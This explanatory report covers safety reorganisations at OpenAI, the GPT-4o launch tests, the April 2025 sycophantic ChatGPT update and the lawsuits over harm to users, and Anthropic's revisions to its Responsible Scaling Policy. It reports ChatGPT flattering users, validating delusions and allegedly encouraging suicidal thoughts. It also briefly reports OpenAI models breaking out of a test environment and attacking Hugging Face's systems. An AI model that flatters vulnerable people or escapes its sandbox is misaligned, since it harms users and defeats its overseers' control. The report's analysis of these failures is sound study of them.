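Superalignment was one of three groups that replaced OpenAI's trust and safety division, according to techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). The others were Safety Systems, which worked on the safe use of current models, and Preparedness, which assessed models for severe risks. In most of the later changes, a leader left or changed jobs, and OpenAI moved the remaining staff into other teams.

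According to Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, only about 16 of some 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained at the company by that August. He told Fortune (2024) that those who left had not coordinated their departures, which he described as "people sort of individually giving up". Kokotajlo was a critic of the company and no longer worked there, so his count is an informed estimate.

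In October 2024, OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI, and moved the team's members to other parts of the company. Rafieyan reported in *Another safety researcher is leaving OpenAI* that the team's head, Miles Brundage, left because he wanted more independence and freedom to publish. Some of the team's work went to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, but Brundage did not specify where the other staff would go, according to Fortune (2024). Rosie Campbell, a close colleague of Brundage, left soon afterwards. She told colleagues that, after his departure and the end of the team, she thought she could do more for safe AGI outside OpenAI.

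In February 2026, OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team, whose purpose, in the company's words, was to keep AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, reported that the team's members had moved to other roles and that its leader, Joshua Achiam, had become "chief futurist". Achiam resigned about five months later.

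The Preparedness team lasted longer but kept changing leaders. Its first head, Aleksander Madry, moved to other research in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had given up the job by April 2025, and OpenAI hired another head in early 2026. Assessing catastrophic risk depends on knowing how earlier models performed and what doubts staff had about them. Some of this is written down, but a new head has to learn the rest while the company prepares its next launch.

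The largest reorganisation came in July 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems since 2024, told colleagues he was leaving. Saachi Jain, who had already led safety teams at OpenAI, replaced him on an interim basis. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) counts this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

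Chen explained in a memo, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and releasing them more quickly, which made safety work harder to coordinate. Other safety leaders also left that summer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been there less than a year. The sales and operations chiefs left in the same period, and one source told Axios that the company was clearing out underperforming leaders. The safety departures may therefore have been partly due to a general change of management.

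In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July, weeks after its models broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson denied this and said that the team still existed, with research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reporting to Jain. The newspaper had also written that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the separate risks, and OpenAI did not dispute that. The two accounts differ mostly on whether specialists who work in different groups but report to the same person are still a team.

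This matters in practice because a model may be acceptable on biology and on hacking when specialists assess each separately, but still be worrying if it can use one ability to help with the other. Someone has to assess the combination, and under the new arrangement that is presumably Jain, who also has to run the rest of safety.

### Separate or embedded safety teams

OpenAI's leaders present these changes as a better way to organise safety. Chen said safety staff should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reports that Brockman argued for "deeper integration" of research, safety, security and model development.

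The argument for embedding safety researchers in development teams has some merit. Many safety problems begin in training, where a researcher working alongside the model's developers can notice a faulty task and get it fixed the same day. A separate team may see the model only when it is nearly finished and the launch date is set. Embedded staff also share their colleagues' machines and tools without having to request access. Separate teams can be isolated. Google's Ethical AI team was separate from the product groups and often had to work without engineers. Superalignment had a famous leader but still could not get the chips OpenAI had publicly promised.

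Embedding safety in research creates a conflict in the chain of command. aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* points out that Glaese reports to Chen, the chief research officer, whose reputation depends on producing better models quickly. If Jain's staff want another month of tests, they must ask people whose own plans would suffer from the delay. Chen describes the conflict quite openly in his memo, giving faster training and shorter release cycles as his reason for reorganising safety. A safety leader outside research could more easily ask whether the cycles should be so short.

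Glaese's background partly addresses this. She came from alignment research and may defend it better than an outsider with less technical credibility could. But that protection depends on one person, and the Superalignment team lost much of its influence when Sutskever stopped coming to work.

Superalignment is also a weaker argument against separate teams than it first appears. It had its own name and goal, but its compute came out of the general research budget, and the vice president of research delivered the refusals. Its failure shows what happens when a separate team without its own budget has to compete every quarter with projects that promise results sooner. A team with a reserved budget and access to the board's Safety and Security Committee would be a fairer test of independence.

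The better arrangement probably depends on the work. People who check training tasks or build safeguards for a particular model should sit with its developers. Research on systems that do not exist yet needs a protected budget, because it will nearly always look less urgent than the next launch. Someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the release should make the final judgement on whether a model is safe enough to release. The two groups would duplicate some work and sometimes disagree, but disagreement before a launch is part of the purpose of separating them.

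### Records of growth or decline

The number of teams OpenAI has closed is a poor measure of its safety work. Twenty-five people who change departments may continue the same research, and a team can keep its name while its members spend their time on product launches. OpenAI could settle much of the argument about its safety work with records that a company of its kind ought to have.

The most useful record would be a quarterly one showing the compute that safety teams requested, received and used, alongside the company's total. Both the amount and the share matter. If safety compute rose from 10 units to 20 while the total rose from 100 to 400, safety researchers could run twice as many experiments, but their share would fall from 10 to 5 per cent. The amount is probably more important for long-term research, while the share is a better guide for monitoring, because there is more to monitor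 when a company trains and runs more models.

The account would also have to give the base for each percentage. In August 2026, OpenAI said that a new monitoring system increased the computing power used for the work it covered by about 20 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This figure is unrelated to the 20 per cent that OpenAI promised in 2023. If the system covered a tenth of OpenAI's computing, for example, it would add only 2 per cent to the total. The added computing is also for monitoring, not for research on how to control future systems.

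OpenAI would also have to measure safety staffing by working time, because a headcount misses people who spend half their time on safety, and use the same definition of safety work before and after each reorganisation. Other useful figures would be how many of the people it reassigned in 2024 and 2026 were still doing safety work a year later, and how long senior posts stayed empty. Launch records could show how many days safety staff had with the final version of a model, what they asked for, and how often a manager overruled them. None of these figures would prove that the work was good, but if all of them steadily worsened, the change would be hard to explain as better integration.

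Compute figures could help OpenAI's competitors, so OpenAI need not publish everything. An outside organisation could examine the records and report only the trend. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would carry out assessments from a secure workspace on its premises (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The stated subjects of the assessments are model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. The four organisations would also be well placed to check budgets and staffing if OpenAI extended the assignment to include them.

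## ChatGPT in use: launch tests, user approval and harm

While OpenAI was reorganising its safety teams, ChatGPT grew to hundreds of millions of users. From May 2024 it ran on GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound. OpenAI launched GPT-4o after hurried safety tests, and eleven months later it released an update that its own expert testers had doubts about. Both decisions now feature in lawsuits over harm to users.

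### One week of tests for GPT-4o

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. It was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, which requires tests for catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. According to a Washington Post investigation reprinted in the Sun Journal, testers squeezed these tests into a single week to meet the launch date OpenAI's leaders had set. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the Post. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

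A representative of the preparedness team said that a week was enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and that the team was rethinking its approach. In April he had agreed with Mira Murati and other leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also held rehearsals and booked evaluators in several cities so that it could start as soon as the final model was ready. A company spokesperson said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

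The fallback plan helps OpenAI's case, because a bad result would not have delayed the launch and staff had less reason to explain one away. But the team also warned OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results, and even good tests are of limited use if the analysis is rushed.

The week covered only the tests for catastrophic risk. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 outside testers looked for harmful behaviour. They started in early March 2024, two months before the launch, and some were still testing in late June, six weeks after it. OpenAI held back some multimedia features in the meantime.

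### The flattering update of April 2025

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees to describe how the company chose its April 2025 update to ChatGPT. Engineers made many versions of GPT-4o and kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, giving new versions to some users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. A version known internally as HH did best. Users preferred its answers and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back every day.

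OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what had changed in training. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek people's approval at the expense of a better answer, for example by flattering them or agreeing with whatever they believe. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals, which measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI concluded that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

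OpenAI's offline tests, which measure a model's performance on fixed sets of tasks without users, generally looked good. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve launches tracked sycophancy, although its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers to questions about suicide and health.

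Expert testers also spent time talking to the model, a step OpenAI calls a "vibe check", and some said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions justified holding back an update with good test results. It released the update because users in the trial had liked the model, and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI and its employees differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI also acknowledges that staff had talked about the risk for some time. Both accounts may be true if the team discussed sycophancy internally but reported only an odd tone. In that case,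 the people who approved the launch could have learned what was wrong by asking the testers what they meant.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI also found more worrying behaviour, such as fuelling anger and urging people to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about a day.

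OpenAI corrected the problem quickly, but the version it restored, GG, had a similar fault. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public explanation, OpenAI told users that they now had a version with "more balanced behavior". This may have been true compared with HH, but the explanation left out what Altman had said about GG.

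In that first explanation, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Three days later it announced that problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, could now block a launch even if the A/B results were good. It also added tests for sycophancy, planned a trial phase for volunteers, and promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. The new rules address the actual mistake because they allow an expert's unease to outweigh good A/B results. But OpenAI did not say who could block a launch, so testers may still have to persuade managers who want to release the product.

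### How approval can reward harm

In an invented example, 1,000 people rate ChatGPT's answers, and ten of them are in a mental health crisis. A candid model gets a thumbs-up from half of the other 990 and from two of the ten, for a total of 497. A flattering model gets one from 60 per cent of the 990 and from nine of the ten, because it tells the ten that their fears or grand ideas are correct. The flattering model wins by 603 to 497, and it would still win by 594 to 497 if all ten disliked its answers.

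Harm to a small group therefore does not show in the average, and people in that group may also approve of what is harming them. Someone who believes he has made a world-changing discovery is likely to enjoy hearing that he is right. Any damage may come weeks after he has approved the response.

A/B tests also involve too few people to detect rare harm easily. OpenAI later analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be about seven people in a trial with 10,000 users, but 560,000 among the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week. The estimate indicates how many vulnerable people a change in the model's personality can reach, but not how much harm ChatGPT did, because many of them would have been ill without it.

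Measuring satisfaction over a longer period solves only part of the problem. OpenAI also tracks how often people return, which a spokesperson defended as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful. Return visits are a sign of usefulness for most products, but people also return to things they have come to depend on. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 981 people who used ChatGPT for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more. In either case, a company that chooses updates by how often people return risks giving the most weight to users who are doing badly.

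Researchers told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy affects the whole industry and that fully addressing it would require substantial changes to how companies train models. Companies can partly address it by testing models directly on long conversations with simulated users in distress, and by not letting high approval ratings offset bad results. This makes a model somewhat less popular, and some of OpenAI's users soon objected strongly.

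### The conflict over retiring GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o from the app. GPT-5 flattered people less and pushed back against delusional ideas. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

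Many users objected that GPT-5 was cold, and some felt that they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. There was a fair case for this, since most of the people who complained were adults who knew what they liked about the model, and removing it suddenly could distress those who relied on it. But their distress also reflected the emotional attachment that worried OpenAI's own researchers. Restoring the model only for subscribers reduced the number of people who used it, but it also meant that OpenAI earned money from those who could not give it up.

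In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced more competitive pressure than ever before. He wrote that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, according to four employees. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. That month, Altman announced that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues, and the company let users choose a friendlier personality.

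In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT after all, and it did so on 13 February despite renewed protests. It said that newer models had much of what people liked about GPT-4o, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that could still have been several hundred thousand people. The percentage also understated demand, because people on the free plan could not choose GPT-4o. Neither of OpenAI's stated reasons concerned safety, so the retirement is not an admission that the model was unsafe.

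### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide that April. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and dissuaded him from telling his parents, according to *Raine v. OpenAI* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Their claims are wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which can make a company liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. They also allege that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

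In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death and attributed it to his misuse of ChatGPT. It said that he had suicidal thoughts before using the chatbot and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. But after the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. If so, ChatGPT could have recommended a crisis line many times and still given harmful answers later. The Raines would also have to prove that those answers contributed to his death, which is much harder than proving that the safeguards failed.

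Adam died two weeks before OpenAI released the update it later withdrew, so that update cannot have played a part in his death. Earlier versions of GPT-4o matter more to his case, including GG, which OpenAI released in late March and restored after withdrawing the update.

At the end of January 2026, a judge coordinated the Raines' case with similar ones so that one court could handle their shared evidence and legal questions. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, while National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts 12. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The coordinated cases were still pending in October,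 when the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more, which Tech Justice Law expects to join them.

In a related federal case that is still pending, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. OpenAI tried to stop the suit, but in April 2026 the court let it continue, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

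### The states' lawsuits

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October. The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe, especially to parents, when it was harmful, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Texas sued on 23 October, claiming that ChatGPT gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, as reported in Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

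Florida's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI moved the launch of GPT-4o up to the day before a Google launch, tested the model for one week when months were necessary, and released it after Altman "personally overruled" staff who wanted more time. Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* quotes these passages. OpenAI staff have confirmed that testing was compressed into one week, but Florida's account omits the outside testers who had been working since March. The allegation about Altman remains unproved.

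Even if Florida proves its claim, the link between the hurried tests and the injuries is weak. The tests were for catastrophic risks, and another month of testing would probably have revealed little about how GPT-4o affects a lonely teenager. The states have better evidence in OpenAI's admission that, almost a year later, it still had no launch test for sycophancy.

The states also allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT flattering and seemingly compassionate to build dependence and increase use. Employees' accounts of the HH trial and the Code Orange memo support part of this, indicating that OpenAI treated frequent use as a measure of success and that the more flattering version scored well on it. But they do not show that anyone wanted users to become dependent. OpenAI withdrew HH despite its good numbers and then replaced GPT-4o with a less flattering model, which is hard to reconcile with a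 deliberate plan.

The evidence that staff had warned about vulnerable users is firmer. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how an earlier model answered questions about eating disorders and suicide, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Even so, in early 2025 OpenAI was searching users' conversations for fraud and foreign influence operations but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress.

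Florida also quotes an email that Jan Leike sent to the board before his team closed in 2024. He wrote that OpenAI put product and revenue first and capabilities second, "with alignment and safety coming third". The email shows that the directors had received a direct warning about priorities. But Leike's team worked on controlling future systems, so his email is weak evidence of whether ChatGPT was safe for its users.

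*‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded to the October suits by saying that no system is perfect. The company pointed to parental controls, break reminders and stricter safeguards for teenagers. According to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), it also said that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that nearly nine in ten use it for learning, information or practical tasks. These figures are relevant to the claim that ChatGPT is addictive for children in general, but they do little to answer the claims about vulnerable users, because a small number of teenagers could still be spending hours a day on it.

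The states want penalties and changes to ChatGPT, and some of their demands go well beyond consumer protection. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they also want limits on developing self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that these are aligned with human values. Klibanoff's *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (2026) notes that Elon Musk, OpenAI's competitor, is backing the Senate campaign of the attorney general who filed the Texas case. Musk's support is a reason to be careful with the attorney general's public statements, but it doesn't affect whether the allegations are true.

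No court had ruled on the substance of the ten states' allegations by early December 2026. If the cases go ahead, the states can demand OpenAI's internal records, including any staff requests for more testing time before May 2024 and the replies to them.

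## Anthropic's promise to pause, and its withdrawal

In September 2023 Anthropic published the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the first safety framework from any AI lab. In it, Anthropic promised to stop training or releasing models whenever its safeguards were not ready. OpenAI's leaders, by contrast, set the launch date for GPT-4o before the final safety tests had begun. Anthropic withdrew its promise in February 2026.

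### How the 2023 policy worked

The RSP applied only to catastrophic risks. Anthropic (2023) defined these as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. The policy would not have covered the kinds of harm at issue in the ChatGPT lawsuits.

Anthropic built the policy from if-then commitments. It described capability thresholds, such as enough skill in biology to help someone make a weapon, and matched them with AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each a set of safeguards against misuse and theft of a model. If a model crossed the next threshold before Anthropic had the stricter ASL-3 safeguards ready, Anthropic had to stop until it had built them. It left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined because it did not yet know what models at those levels would be able to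 do.

Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement on British government proposals, describes the commitment to pause as perhaps the most notable part of a policy that the company was "unilaterally adopting".

The promise to pause had an exception in a footnote, which Williams and Freund trace through the policy's versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic committed to pressing the US government to act in that case. The change made the promise to pause much easier to escape, because it is fairly ordinary for a competitor to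 have weaker safeguards.

Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing staff to develop the classifiers that block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. The company put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version.

But Anthropic also changed the rules while applying them. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that in the first year it finished one round of tests three days late and left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged these lapses harmless and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3 and had to meet its security standard, Anthropic narrowed that standard so that it did not require stopping sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.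 It reasoned, plausibly, that few employees could do this and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with an unusual additional body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints part of the board and whose members have no financial stake in the company. When Anthropic described the arrangement in 2023, it planned for the Trust to eventually appoint a majority of the board, though a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The trustees can choose directors who take safety seriously, but this influence works slowly, and they do not approve individual launches.

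The Trust has less power over the RSP. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Trust. The trustees could therefore argue against withdrawing the pause commitment but could not veto the change. Anthropic's public explanation does not include their views.

The trustees do have a veto when the argument that a risky model adds little to the danger from other companies' models plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead with it. Both the board and the Trust must then approve the report that contains the argument. In April 2026 Anthropic also gave the trustees the right to request an outside review of its risk reports, to approve the reviewers and to receive regular briefings.

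### Version 3.0 compared with the earlier policy

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Anthropic promises not to train or release the model, with an exception for competitors' conduct | No general promise; Anthropic delays in two situations that depend on competitors |
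| Unilateral commitments | In form, all of them | Keep at least the ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons; publish goals and reports |
| Security against theft by states | Part of the future ASL-4 standard | A recommendation for the industry |
| AI that does AI research | Two thresholds, the lower one being a model that can do an entry-level researcher's work | One threshold: a model that could fit two years of AI progress into one |
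| Future safeguards | Higher safety levels, mostly undefined | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public, non-binding goals |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and on safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Outside review | Input from outside experts | A full public review, but only under narrow conditions |

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a model that passes the AI research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead. The second is when all competitors with such models have strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse. If a single competitor introduces a better safeguard at similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but will not necessarily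 delay.

Williams and Freund point out that this reverses Anthropic's starting position. The company used to start from a high level of protection, which it could lower if competitors did not match it. Now it starts from a lower level and promises more only if competitors do the same or it is well ahead of them.

The security change is the clearest reduction. RAND, a research organisation, defines five levels of protection for model weights. Security Level 4 is meant to withstand state-level attackers, and Anthropic had in effect promised that level for its later models. Version 3.0 lists it only as a recommendation. Anthropic did not lower the protections already in place.

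The Frontier Safety Roadmap, in which Anthropic sets itself public goals and grades its own progress, is supposed to replace some of the pressure that the old deadlines put on staff. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company achieved one of the harder goals in October 2026, almost three months early. It had built an automated system to look for ways around its biological weapons classifiers, and compared the results with those of the hundreds of people it pays for finding such flaws. Other goals were easier. One, completed in April, only required Anthropic to launch some ambitious security research projects.

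Anthropic has to use its Risk Reports to assess the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and to explain why the benefits justify that danger. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument about misaligned models into eight claims and lists ways the argument could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

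Anthropic must have these reports reviewed by outsiders only if a model has passed the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The reviewers receive a nearly complete version and publish their comments. They must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. These are good rules, but Anthropic decides whether a model has passed the threshold.

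### Changes since February

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. On 2 April, after readers asked about pausing, it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too. It described this as a clarification, which is accurate, since Anthropic was already free to pause and did not promise to.

The later changes to the thresholds matter more. In May Anthropic redefined the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Previously, a model crossed it if it could significantly help a team with moderate resources and expert support. Now the model has to be able to replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit. The new threshold is more precisely defined but probably harder to reach.

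The AI research threshold determines when Anthropic must delay for competitive reasons and when it needs an outside review. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from 8 July, the threshold is met if the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research.

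Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold improvement. Two such years' progress, roughly an 81-fold improvement, would have to happen in one year.

Anthropic added that the threshold is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, so that the overall pace of progress stays the same. For example, if a chip shortage would have halved progress but AI doubled it again, the lab would depend on its models for half its progress without having crossed the threshold in this way. Anthropic excludes this case because it wants to detect runaway acceleration. But heavy dependence on AI for research is itself a safety concern, because a misaligned model could influence how the lab trains and tests the next one.

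Version 3.4 also reduced how many employees must be able to read the complete Risk Reports, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200. This protects secrets as the company grows, but leaves fewer colleagues who could notice a weak argument. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

### Anthropic's three reasons

Anthropic's first reason was that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic cannot show that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still unclear, and such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish.

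When Anthropic had been unsure in the past, it had applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, so uncertainty alone did not prevent it from keeping the promise. But uncertainty did make it harder to persuade governments and competitors to act, because the company could not say whether its own model was dangerous.

The same problem had come up with AI research two weeks before the rewrite. Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower of the two research thresholds, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk from misaligned models to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 removed the threshold. Anthropic was probably not trying to avoid the work, since it was already publishing reports on this risk voluntarily,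 but it no longer faced a requirement that it might soon have had to meet.

The second reason was slow government action. Anthropic had hoped that by the time models became much more dangerous, governments would require similar safeguards from everyone. Instead, it wrote, the political climate had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. Williams and Freund reply that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it. In early 2026, they thought it was doing less than its own argument required.

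Anthropic's third reason was that one company may be unable to achieve the highest safeguards alone. The company cited RAND's judgement that Security Level 5, which is meant to stop the most capable states' top-priority operations, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. This is a good reason not to promise Level 5, but a much weaker one for withdrawing the promise of Level 4, which RAND ranks lower. For Level 4, Anthropic has to rely more on the argument that the cost would put it at a disadvantage.

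### When does one lab's pause help?

This creates a collective-action problem. Everyone would be better off if all the labs were careful, but a lab that is careful alone may fall behind without making the world safer. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", which means it withdrew the promise before it ever had to pause.

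An example with invented numbers shows what the argument depends on. Two labs, Careful and Hasty, each plan to release a powerful model this year. Careful's model has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and Hasty's has a 4 per cent chance. Because these chances are small, the total risk is roughly their sum, 6 per cent. If Careful pauses to finish its safeguards, the risk from its model falls to 0.5 per cent.

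| What happens | Risk from Careful | Risk from Hasty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lab pauses | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| Careful pauses and Hasty keeps to its plans | 0.5% | 4% | 4.5% |
| Careful pauses and Hasty speeds up | 0.5% | 5.5% | 6% |
| Careful pauses and Hasty speeds up a lot | 0.5% | 7% | 7.5% |
| Both pause | 0.5% | 2% | 2.5% |

Careful's pause removes 1.5 percentage points of risk, but it makes the world more dangerous overall if Hasty's response adds more than that. Hasty might win Careful's customers and spend the money on a larger training run, or hire researchers who are tired of waiting. It might also have to do without the safety methods that Careful would have published.

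However, Hasty is probably already working about as fast as its chips and staff allow. If so, a competitor's pause would not speed it up much at first, and the second row of the table is the most realistic. A longer pause would help Hasty more, because few customers change supplier when a model is six weeks late, but many would in two years. Anthropic's argument is therefore fairly strong against the long, open-ended pause that ASL-4 or ASL-5 might have required, but weak against a short one, which the withdrawn promise also covered.

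The two situations in which Anthropic still promises to delay fit this reasoning. If Anthropic is far ahead, no lab like Hasty is close enough to take advantage of the delay. If all its competitors have strong safeguards, the lab that takes the lead will not be a dangerous one. Neither situation covers a close race with a careless competitor, which is where Anthropic thinks the industry may be heading. In such a race, Anthropic would decide case by case whether to delay.

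### GovAI's assessment and the complaint about trust

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, had a "rather negative" first reaction to version 3.0. They thought that without the pause commitment, Anthropic was more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, such a release would have publicly broken a famous promise. A pause would also have been a costly and therefore credible signal that the danger was real. Williams and Freund do not expect a report admitting high risk to get nearly as much attention.

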